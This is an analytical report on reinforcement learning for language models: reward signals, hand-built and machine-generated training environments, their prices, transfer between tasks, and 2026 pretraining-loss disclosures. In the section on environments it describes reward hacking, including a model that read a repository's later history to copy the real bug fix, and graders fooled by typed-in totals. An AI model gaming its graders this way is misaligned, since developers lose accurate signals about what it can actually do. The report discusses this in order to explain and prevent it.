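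His explanation is that most of the information in pretraining has little to do with whether a solution is right. An example is the exact wording of a sentence in the middle of the solution. For getting correct solutions, the adjustments from predicting such details are mostly noise, and they can drown out the few that matter. A pass-or-fail reward carries very little information, but all of it concerns success.

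As evidence, Millidge compares reinforcement learning with imitation on the same data. A laboratory can collect a model's own correct answers and train the model to imitate them, which provides a signal at every token. If the number of bits in the training signal determined how much a model improved, imitation should easily beat reinforcement learning, but Millidge says it does worse in practice. He gives no measurements and describes the essay as speculative. His argument also applies only to a model's own answers, since DeepSeek's distillation of R1 showed that imitating a stronger model can beat reinforcement learning.

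Millidge accepts that a few bits can't teach a model very much. In his account, reinforcement learning moves a model a short distance in a very precise direction, so it can't teach a language from scratch. Laboratories therefore add "mid-training" between pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which the model imitates examples of the kind of work they want. The model then succeeds often enough for the reward to be informative. Game-playing systems that started from nothing needed so much practice because the reward had to supply everything they learned.

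Like Welling in 2019, he connects this to the bitter lesson by noting that scale can reduce variance but not bias. He argues that a well-trained language model is especially sensitive to bias, which would explain why a tiny mismatch in probabilities can ruin a training run. The 9 points that Khatri and colleagues gained from more precise arithmetic fit this explanation well.

### Choosing tasks and grading them more finely

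A reward is most informative when the model succeeds 50% of the time, so laboratories can choose problems near that level and replace them as the model improves. Patel suggests that this is partly why self-play worked so well in games, since an equally strong opponent keeps the success rate near 50%. ScaleRL applies a simple version of the idea by dropping any problem the model already solves at least 90% of the time.

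Choosing tasks well can raise the information per attempt about 12-fold compared with tasks that the model solves 1% of the time. But lengthening an attempt from 10,000 to a million tokens cuts the information per token by a factor of 100, so good task selection can offset only part of that loss.

Another remedy is a reward with more than two values. A score with 32 equally likely levels could carry 5 bits, and Ord grants that partial credit may help where there is a sensible way to award it. But he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from any one score. Rewards during the task would provide more information, as they did for OpenAI Five, though DeepSeek's attempt to score individual reasoning steps failed. People also learn much more from a long project than whether it succeeded. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur whose company fails, and notes that nobody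 knows how to give models an equivalent way to learn.

### What happened in the following year

Progress did not slow after Ord's warning. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he thought this would take most of a decade. His evidence includes an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluation organization, and he says AI is already greatly speeding up its own development.

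Ord's estimate of the returns could still be right, since companies can make progress despite poor returns by spending more or by improving something else. But he also assumed that gains from pretraining had stalled, and OpenAI's training losses show pretraining improving faster in 2026 than in the years before. His conclusion that longer thinking was the only form of scaling left now looks wrong.

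In September 2026, Patel asked three researchers why reinforcement learning was working better than people had expected (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). They were Millidge; John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines; and Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten. 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of the discussion, reports that Millidge gave much of the credit to mid-training. He estimated that mid-training takes a model about 80% of the way to the performance it reaches after reinforcement learning. Some of the gains attributed to reinforcement learning may therefore come from the examples used in mid-training.

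O'Neill compared learning a single task to a phase change, in which a model's success rate can jump from 0.5% to 90%. Averaged over dozens of tasks, these jumps look like steady improvement. GRPO's arithmetic may explain the jumps, since successes are rare at first but each one makes the next more likely. O'Neill also described the field's progress as a series of curves, each with diminishing returns. Reinforcement learning took over as pretraining slowed, and together the curves looked like a straight line. On this view, a ceiling like ScaleRL's is normal, and continued progress depends on finding the next curve.

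Pretraining on text worked, although Schulman recalled that researchers in OpenAI's early days suspected it would never produce intelligence. They thought the important parts were such a small share of the loss that noise would drown them out. The failure of that argument should make people cautious about Millidge's explanation.

The remaining disagreement is about how broadly reinforcement learning improves models. Ord guesses that it makes them very good at the tasks that laboratories choose but adds little elsewhere, so new models will show unplanned abilities less often than GPT-3 and GPT-4 did. Millidge says much the same in his essay, but in the discussion he said that reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent in practice. Schulman added that models trained on tasks that are easy to check have also improved on tasks that are hard to check, which nobody had a strong reason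 to expect. One drawback, he said, is that models trained this way keep reusing the same themes and character names in their stories.

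## Training tasks made by people

Somebody has to make the tasks a model trains on in reinforcement learning, so it matters a great deal how broadly that training improves the model. AlphaZero needed one environment per game, and it could generate as many practice games from the rules of chess as its computers could handle. A laboratory that wants a language model to repair software, keep accounts and update customer records needs environments for all of these, and people still build many of them by hand. Critics say this looks like the habit Sutton warned against, because experts are adding one skill at a time. Defenders see the tasks as data for a general method, like the web text used in pretraining.

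### What an environment contains

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain collected the views of 18 people at companies that build environments and at laboratories that use them. In their account, an environment consists of the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and whatever determines their effects, such as files and simulated applications. A task adds a written instruction and a grader, which scores the result. The grader may be a set of software tests or another language model.

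One example is a copy of the spreadsheet program Excel. Suppose the open file lists 5,000 sales, with a region and an amount for each, and the task is to make a pivot table of revenue by region, which is a summary that the program builds from the raw rows. The model reads the state of the sheet, selects the data, inserts the table, and chooses which column to group by and which to add up. The copy of Excel carries out each action and returns the new state. When the model finishes, the grader compares the file with a reference solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The laboratory runs many attempts in parallel, and an algorithm such as GRPO makes the actions from successful attempts more likely.

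Even this grader is easy to get wrong. If it checks only the totals, a model can add them up elsewhere and type them in, and training will reward it even though it never made a pivot table. If the grader requires the exact layout of the reference, it will fail a correct table that lists the regions in another order. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, and each needs its own instruction and a way to check the result.

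The tasks also have to be the right difficulty, since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task when all its attempts get the same score. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the model never solves may be impossible, so some builders have another person try it without seeing the solution.

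### Who builds them, and what they cost

More than 35 companies had started selling environments by January 2026, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.) Software engineers build the environments, and professionals such as finance workers, doctors and lawyers often design the tasks for their own fields, write the expected solutions and specify what earns a reward. Companies such as Surge and Mercor recruit these professionals. OpenAI bought hundreds of copied websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for its user.

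Barber and Denain gathered the following prices, the first of which comes from SemiAnalysis.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Accurate copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

At these prices, a $20,000 website with 200 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $220,000. More than 90% of that would pay for the tasks, which require someone to decide what to ask and how to score it.

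The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That is small compared with spending on compute. OpenAI alone was projected to spend around $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main difficulty was keeping up quality while producing more tasks, a problem that money does not remove. Managers have to motivate contractors, check their work and make sure they aren't using a language model to do it.

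Laboratories use the environments mainly for reinforcement learning. An employee at one startup estimated that requests for reinforcement learning tasks outnumbered those for benchmarks 10 or 20 to one. Laboratories also save successful attempts at the tasks and use them as examples in mid-training, so an expert's task can influence a model through imitation as well as reward.

### One skill at a time

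In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel treats this industry as evidence that models learn poorly, since people don't rehearse every piece of software they might need before they start working. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, it is pointless to train them in advance on web browsers and Excel. If they won't, he thinks AI that can do nearly all knowledge work is not close.

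Patel's main example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do this. Patel thinks this misses why human workers are valuable. Nobody has to build a training pipeline to teach them how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

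Patel answers two objections. The first is that laboratories need this training only until they have an automated AI researcher that can work out how to make models learn better. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. He adds that automating AI research does not require teaching a model a consultant's PowerPoint skills. The second objection is that teaching a skill once and copying it is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it on the job. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company.

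The macrophage example is convincing, but the argument based on what laboratories buy is weaker. A company whose customers want slides this year has good reason to buy slide-making tasks, even if it expects its models to learn such things for themselves in two years. The purchases show that models need the training now, which few people dispute, but they are weaker evidence of what the buyers expect later.

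### Work without an answer key

Many valuable tasks have no reference solution. For example, several programs may pass the same tests even though some are much better designed than others. For such work, laboratories often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model applies to each attempt. A rubric for a legal memo might give points for citing the right statute, noticing a conflicting precedent and stating how certain the conclusion is. Kourabi and Patel report that people were writing most rubrics at the beginning of 2026, though some companies were trying to have models write them.

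Grading with rubrics brings reinforcement learning closest to the practice Sutton criticized, building human knowledge into AI systems. AlphaGo Zero's reward depended only on who won, so it could win with moves no expert would have recommended. A rubric describes what an expert thinks good work looks like. It puts human knowledge into the reward, as OpenAI did when it gave points for destroying a barracks in Dota 2. A model that found a better way to write a memo might therefore lose points for it.

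Models also learn to get high scores without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. They cite a case from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software repairs. Each task returns a project to its state before someone fixed a bug, but the project's files can include a record of later changes, with the real fix among them, and a model looked at that record. A copied fix passes every test and earns the full reward, so training on such a task would teach the model to look up answers.

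An engineer can close this loophole by deleting the later history, but one founder said that checking a grader for reward hacking takes many rounds of revision. More compute can make the problem worse, because a model that makes more attempts has more chances to find a flaw and practice exploiting it. Chess programs never had this problem, but people may have to keep repairing the graders for office work as training grows. Barber and Denain report, however, that models had become better at not exploiting graders over the previous year.

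### Tasks in place of web text

The best-known defense of training on many such tasks comes from Mechanize, a company that sells them. It announced itself as a startup developing virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data for the full automation of the economy. Two of its writers, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, had earlier worked on the corrected Chinchilla formula. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* predicts that a shortage of realistic environments will soon severely hold back reinforcement learning. Mechanize would profit from that shortage, so its forecasts of demand deserve more suspicion than its arguments about how training works.

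*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with language modeling before GPT-3, when developers had to adjust a pretrained model separately for each task. Training GPT-3 on a large and varied body of text made much of that work unnecessary. Barnett and colleagues agree with the critics that current reinforcement learning generalizes poorly. They attribute this to the small number of training environments, and expect that training on thousands of varied ones will produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks.

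They measure the amount of training by how long people would need to do the same tasks. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 trained on 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years without a break at five minutes each. Raising the compute a thousandfold, to the level of leading pretraining runs, would require about 6,000 years of tasks, which they round up to 10,000. The 600,000 figure is uncertain because it matches the number of reasoning examples that DeepSeek used for imitation, while R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only about 330,000 questions, including repeats.

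Ten thousand years of tasks would be about 11 million tasks if each took a person eight hours to complete. Making them by hand at $1,000 each would cost $11 billion. Barnett and colleagues propose to avoid much of this work through "replication training", in which the model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and must write one that behaves identically. The grader can run both programs and compare their behavior. A great deal of software already exists to use as originals because people wrote it for their own purposes, just as they wrote web pages.

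This proposal makes the comparison with web text much more convincing. Text from the internet also contains human knowledge about thousands of subjects, yet most people count pretraining as a success for general methods. The learning algorithm for tasks is just as general, since GRPO works the same way on an equation and a spreadsheet. Most current tasks differ from web text because somebody has to commission them. Replication training partly removes that difference for software, though Barnett and colleagues say that good tests still take substantial engineering. They also doubt that replication training would teach high-level management or planning outside software.

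### Environments made by machines

Machines already do much of the work of turning existing software into tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from public projects on GitHub. A language model wrote instructions for installing each project. The pipeline kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change and all the tests that had failed passed afterward. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the proposed changes. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks, also taken from GitHub, to train its V3.2 model.

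Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, generated environments with no existing software to copy. They gave GPT-5 the names of 100 popular websites and had it invent 1,000 applications, covering areas such as shopping, travel and finance. For each application it then wrote:

- ten tasks that a user might want done
- a database with sample records that make those tasks possible
- the tools an agent can use to read and change the database, in about 2,000 lines of code
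- code that compares the database before and after an attempt, to help judge whether the agent succeeded

When the code failed to run, the pipeline sent the error message back to GPT-5 for another try. Generating 100 environments cost about $57, or roughly 6 cents per task. Laboratories pay $200 or more for a task made by a person. However, the generated tasks are much shorter than a day's work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically needed about six steps for each.

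Wang and colleagues then trained small Qwen models with GRPO on 526 of the environments and tested them on three outside tool-use benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 53.8 to 65.9 on the first, from 26.4 to 33.5 on the second and from 6.7 to 11.2 on the third. These gains depended on having a variety of environments, since training a smaller model on only 10 made it much worse, while training on 100 brought large gains and 526 brought more.

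The gains were mainly on easy tasks. On the first benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on tasks that needed few tool calls and only 1.1 on those that needed many. The environments were also unreliable. When two language models inspected a sample of 100, one found bugs in 74% and the other in 83%, though the bugs made only 12% to 14% of tasks impossible. A laboratory researcher similarly complained to Barber and Denain that many of the copied websites developers had quickly generated with AI were useless.

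Good grading mattered more than the number of bugs might suggest. The same 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.5 on the first benchmark when a language model alone judged its training attempts, 60.0 when only code did, and 65.9 when the language model could also see the results of the code. Some human choices still had side effects. Wang and colleagues penalized badly formatted tool calls, and the model became worse at recognizing requests that none of its tools could handle, probably because the penalty made it call tools too readily.

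Machines can also make existing tasks harder. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a method that lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate on one benchmark from 86.7% to 28.6%. In all nine comparisons, models trained on attempts at the harder versions did better than models trained on attempts at the originals. The models learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the results suggest that machines can keep supplying difficult tasks after a model has mastered the ones people wrote.

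Mechanize itself argued against relying on cheap tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, expected a single attempt to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts per task, one training run would use

$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480$$

of compute on each task, and five runs would use $2,400. They concluded that saving money on the tasks would waste much more expensive compute, and that laboratories would turn to specialists who spend months crafting them. In *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025), they had already argued that simple labeling by low-paid workers was no longer enough for current models.

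The $2,400 estimate is probably too high, because it uses the price customers pay for tokens and assumes four times as many attempts per question as DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero. The reasoning still holds at a quarter of that amount. But it supports using good tasks, whoever makes them, and would be a reason to prefer human experts only as long as machines could not produce tasks of the same quality.

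Machine-generated tasks become more important as models approach expert level. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that most current methods draw on existing human skills or software. Going beyond expert level will be harder because AI systems will have to create better training data than people have ever produced. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, since setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

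### How much carries over

If practice on some tasks improved a model at all the others, people would not need to make training tasks for every profession. Xi, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), using five text-based environments. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time and then measured its score in all five.

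| Training environment | Change there, in points | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld (household chores) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The model gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 in others. Skills carried over much better within a single environment. Training only on WebShop's easy tasks raised the score on its hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Cobbe and colleagues had similarly found that agents in Procgen could learn to handle new levels of a game they had practiced.

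Individual results varied widely around the averages. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the search bar, while the trained one learned to search for the key details. Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues believe the model came to depend on that list, which WebShop doesn't provide.

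Adding skills one after another worked well. A model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than a model trained on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score barely changed. One general model can therefore learn many skills with little forgetting, but in this study most of the improvement in each skill required practice in its own environment.

Other studies give conflicting results about where transfer occurs. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also reports large gains in the training environment and frequent losses in others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that after a Qwen model and a Gemma model trained on identical mathematics data, their performance moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. So the result of training depends on the base model as well as the tasks. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for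 Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), mathematics was the only subject in which training improved performance in every other field tested. A founder told Barber and Denain, however, that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well. Both could be right, because the fields in the study included general reasoning and database queries, which may be closer to mathematics than most office work is.

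*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a different kind of model, one that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Reinforcement learning on command-line data alone raised the model's score in the command-line environment by 14 points and its scores in three other kinds of environment by 5 to 12 points. Knowledge of how software behaves may carry over to new environments more easily than skill at using it.

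More variety seems to improve transfer. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits power laws to three ways of expanding the training data. In all 21 settings tested, adding environments helped most, followed by adding tasks within them and then adding attempts at the same tasks. For one Llama model, the exponents were 0.36, 0.23 and 0.09. If these laws have the same form as those for pretraining, doubling each quantity would reduce the part of the error that depends on it by 22%, 15% and 6%. *ReSyn* (2026) reports that a model learned more when the same number of problems was spread across more machine-written environments.

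Changing the environments in response to the agent's failures may also help. *SEAL* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning raised average scores with unfamiliar tools by only about one point, while adapting the environments in this way produced gains 2.2 to 4.3 times as large.

These results give some support to the prediction of Barnett and colleagues. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), an academic position paper, also argues that general agents need a greater range of environments. But nobody has published a test at the scale Mechanize describes. Most models in these experiments are small, and leading laboratories train far larger ones on many more tasks. In September 2026, Forethought still judged that reinforcement learning generalized only to a fairly limited extent, and suggested that automating AI research might require environments for most parts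 of the work.

### Specializing without building in knowledge

Training a system for one field is different from telling it what people know about that field. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to defend specialized AI while accepting the bitter lesson. They write that as computing power grows, people will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, co-wrote the paper.

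AlphaZero, which uses a separate network for each game, fits this description well, and hardly anyone takes that as evidence against Sutton. Forethought makes the related point that trained networks generalize badly while learning algorithms generalize very well. By this standard, the Excel environment is mostly specialization, because its grader contains the right totals but no advice about how to make a pivot table.

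The distinction is harder to apply to rubrics and worked examples because they contain advice. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is also mixed. They credit the success of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, partly to design choices made specifically for that problem, which is a way of building in knowledge.

Sutton predicts that such knowledge reduces the benefit of more data and compute. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* found that rewarding agents for progress along the way, instead of only for the final result, was worth as much as having 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts, but did not change the exponents for environments or tasks. In this case, human guidance gave training a better start without making it scale less well.

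### Better environments and the pace of progress

In 2025 some forecasters expected better reinforcement learning environments to cause a sudden jump in AI abilities. They argued that laboratories had greatly increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning, but that poor environments had limited the gains. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disagreed. He expected better environments to be an important source of progress over the next year or two, but only enough to keep the existing trend going.

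Greenblatt's reasoning applies to technological trends in general. Steady AI progress is the combined result of many advances, each of which seems big enough to change the trend to the people working on it. Better environments had probably produced much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so extending that trend already assumes further improvements of this kind. A company that puts more effort into environments also has to take it from other work, which was probably almost as useful. Greenblatt allowed that an unusual breakthrough could still speed up progress.

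The record for 2025 supports him. Forethought writes that the limited supply of good internet text would have slowed progress that year, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. Progress in 2026 is harder to interpret because OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster early that year. Even if models improved faster than the old trend, better environments would be only one of several possible causes.

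Greenblatt also guessed that it would take about three years before AI systems could build high-quality environments mostly by themselves. *Agent World Model* appeared about half a year later and presented 1,000 environments made with almost no human input beyond a list of names. They probably don't meet his standard, because many had bugs and they helped little with hard tasks, but progress toward it has been quick.

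### What would settle the dispute

A good test would be to train copies of one large model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of work, none of them accounting, and then compare each copy at accounting with a model trained on it. If the gap kept shrinking as the kinds of work increased, varied tasks would be helping reinforcement learning generalize, as varied text did for GPT-3. If training on 1,000 kinds of work still left a gap as large as the one Xi and colleagues found, people or machines would have to create training tasks for each profession separately.

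A laboratory could test whether machine-generated tasks can replace expert-written ones by training the same model twice with equal compute, once on each kind of task, and testing both versions on real work that neither set was based on. If the generated tasks did as well, human labor would no longer limit how much compute a laboratory could use. The comparison should include work that only a rubric can grade, because machines have so far had most of their success where software can check the result. Laboratories' budgets offer a rougher indication, since the hours of expert work needed for each new skill should fall over the years if Sutton's pattern holds, and stay level or rise if it doesn't.

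None of this would fully answer Dwarkesh Patel's objection, which is about what happens after training. To test that, someone would have to put a model to work in the biologist's laboratory, correct it a few times, and check whether it still recognized macrophages a month later, without anyone having built a training environment for the task.

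## How much progress came from compute, better algorithms and reinforcement learning

A developer can improve a language model by spending more compute, finding better algorithms, or training it further on tasks with a reward (reinforcement learning). Outsiders usually see only the finished model, which combines these gains. At the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made the gains a little easier to separate by publishing the pretraining losses of their models. Developers measure this loss before reinforcement learning starts, so comparing it with the finished model's abilities gives a rough idea of how much the later training added.

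### The published losses

Pachocki released OpenAI's figures on November 22 as part of a safety proposal. Under the proposal, companies would set limits based partly on loss, and would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it does not account for reinforcement learning.

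OpenAI measures its models' loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. These losses correspond to a perplexity of 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for the unreleased model, where a perplexity of 2 means that predicting the next token is on average as uncertain as choosing between two equally likely tokens.

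The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 by June 2024, and was still 0.279 in February 2025. It then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Anthropic's strongest internal model, from November, has a loss of 0.225.

Anthropic's reported losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean its models are better at prediction. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Suppose a line of code has 40 characters in 10 tokens, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave those tokens add up to 10. The loss is then 1.0 per token but 0.25 per character. The choice of data also matters, because repetitive code gives a lower loss than unusual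 code.

Even percentage changes are hard to compare, because the part of the loss that no model can remove may be larger in one company's test set than in the other's. But the two curves have a similar shape, with slow progress until 2025 and much faster progress in 2026.

### Gains at nearly equal loss

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, and the table compares both versions with the published losses. The index scores in the last column come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a common name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

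| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index, a gain that takes well over a year at the pace of the best models since late 2024. GPT-4.5 predicted code clearly better than o3 but scored 12 points lower because OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length. Kaplan points out that a limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

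Scores rose by about 10 points across the three Claude models, with no measurable change in loss. The first increase, from 3.5 to 3.6, is within Epoch AI's margin of error. The second is clearer and came with the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of these differences. Epoch AI tested o3 at its high setting and let Claude 3.7 Sonnet use up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, so some of the gain came from test-time compute, although the models had to learn to use it. Training after pretraining also includes imitation of worked examples, and the loss figures can't separate the effect of imitation from that of the rewards.

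The contrast is even larger over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 152 over the same period. The blog concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, apart from GPT-4.5's greater size.

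That conclusion probably understates progress in pretraining. A company that gets better at pretraining can either lower the loss or reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model. The leading laboratories were releasing surprisingly good smaller models during this period, so some of their progress in pretraining probably went into lowering costs, which a chart of losses doesn't show.

In 2026 loss and ability have mostly improved together. Between Fable 5 and the November internal model, the loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and their index score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. The relationship is loose from one model to the next. Fable 5.1 scored almost 5 points higher than Fable 5 with nearly the same loss, and an internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower index score.

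### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

Cotra and Denain, writing for the evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would need about seven months to repeat its progress from 2022 through 2025. The multiple is uncertain, and 机器之心 reports METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. The capability index did not speed up nearly as much.

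The break could partly be a measurement artifact. Toby Ord suspects this, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, which is skeptical. The blog also reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some real improvement and make the early part of the curve look too flat. Ord has also objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their general improvement.

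Another explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, argues that public information accounts for most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Co-founder Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the results of this research with the much larger amount of compute it had gained since. The time between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra also looks long enough for at least one more large training run.

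If this explanation is right, the fast rate should not last, because a company can use up a backlog only once. This is plausible for OpenAI, and gw presents it as the default hypothesis rather than as certain. But Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, which problems inside OpenAI can't explain.

METR has since suggested why the trend in loss changed while the trend in the capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's suggestion that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token straight away, while many benchmarks let it think first. A model can therefore get better at thinking without its loss changing, as o1 did, or predict much better without using its thinking time any better. METR calls this a hypothesis and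 has reviewed it less thoroughly than it reviews its usual reports.

The index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. Epoch AI connects this change with reasoning models. It dates the change to April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1, but such dates are imprecise. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, apparently also because of reasoning models.

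In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist breaks the index down by company. The change in 2024 came from an acceleration at OpenAI, which then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not rise until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Many people have attributed this second change to coding agents that help with AI research. Nostalgebraist suggests it could simply be reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. If so, each company's pace has doubled once, and there is no sign yet of AI speeding up its own development.

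This is a good reason not to infer a feedback loop from the index alone. However, Anthropic's base models also improved a lot between February 2025 and April 2026, so better pretraining could explain some of the acceleration.

### Progress at a fixed loss

The comparisons so far rely on a few pairs of models. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), used 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, which let him measure their losses himself. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from the loss $L$ of its base model and its release date $t$ in years:

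$$\text{index} = a - bL + 6.9\,t$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. If two models have equally good base models and one came out a year later, the formula predicts that the later one scores 6.9 points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

The formula accounts for about 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov corrected for differences in how the models split text into tokens, and used only text from after the models' training data ended. The result was much the same whether he measured loss on web pages, code or miscellaneous text. This weakens the objection to OpenAI's use of code, at least for open models.

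Ivanov concludes that if the result held for the leading companies, Pachocki's proposed limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, because the other half would continue. He considers it far from certain that the result would hold. Companies would also respond to a limit by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

They could also manipulate the loss. Ivanov notes that a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any text that contains a Z, but could otherwise be extremely capable. Kaplan gives a more realistic example, in which a company changes how it ends pretraining and makes the loss look worse while hardly affecting the finished model. The company would lose very little by doing this, because customers don't pay for a low loss.

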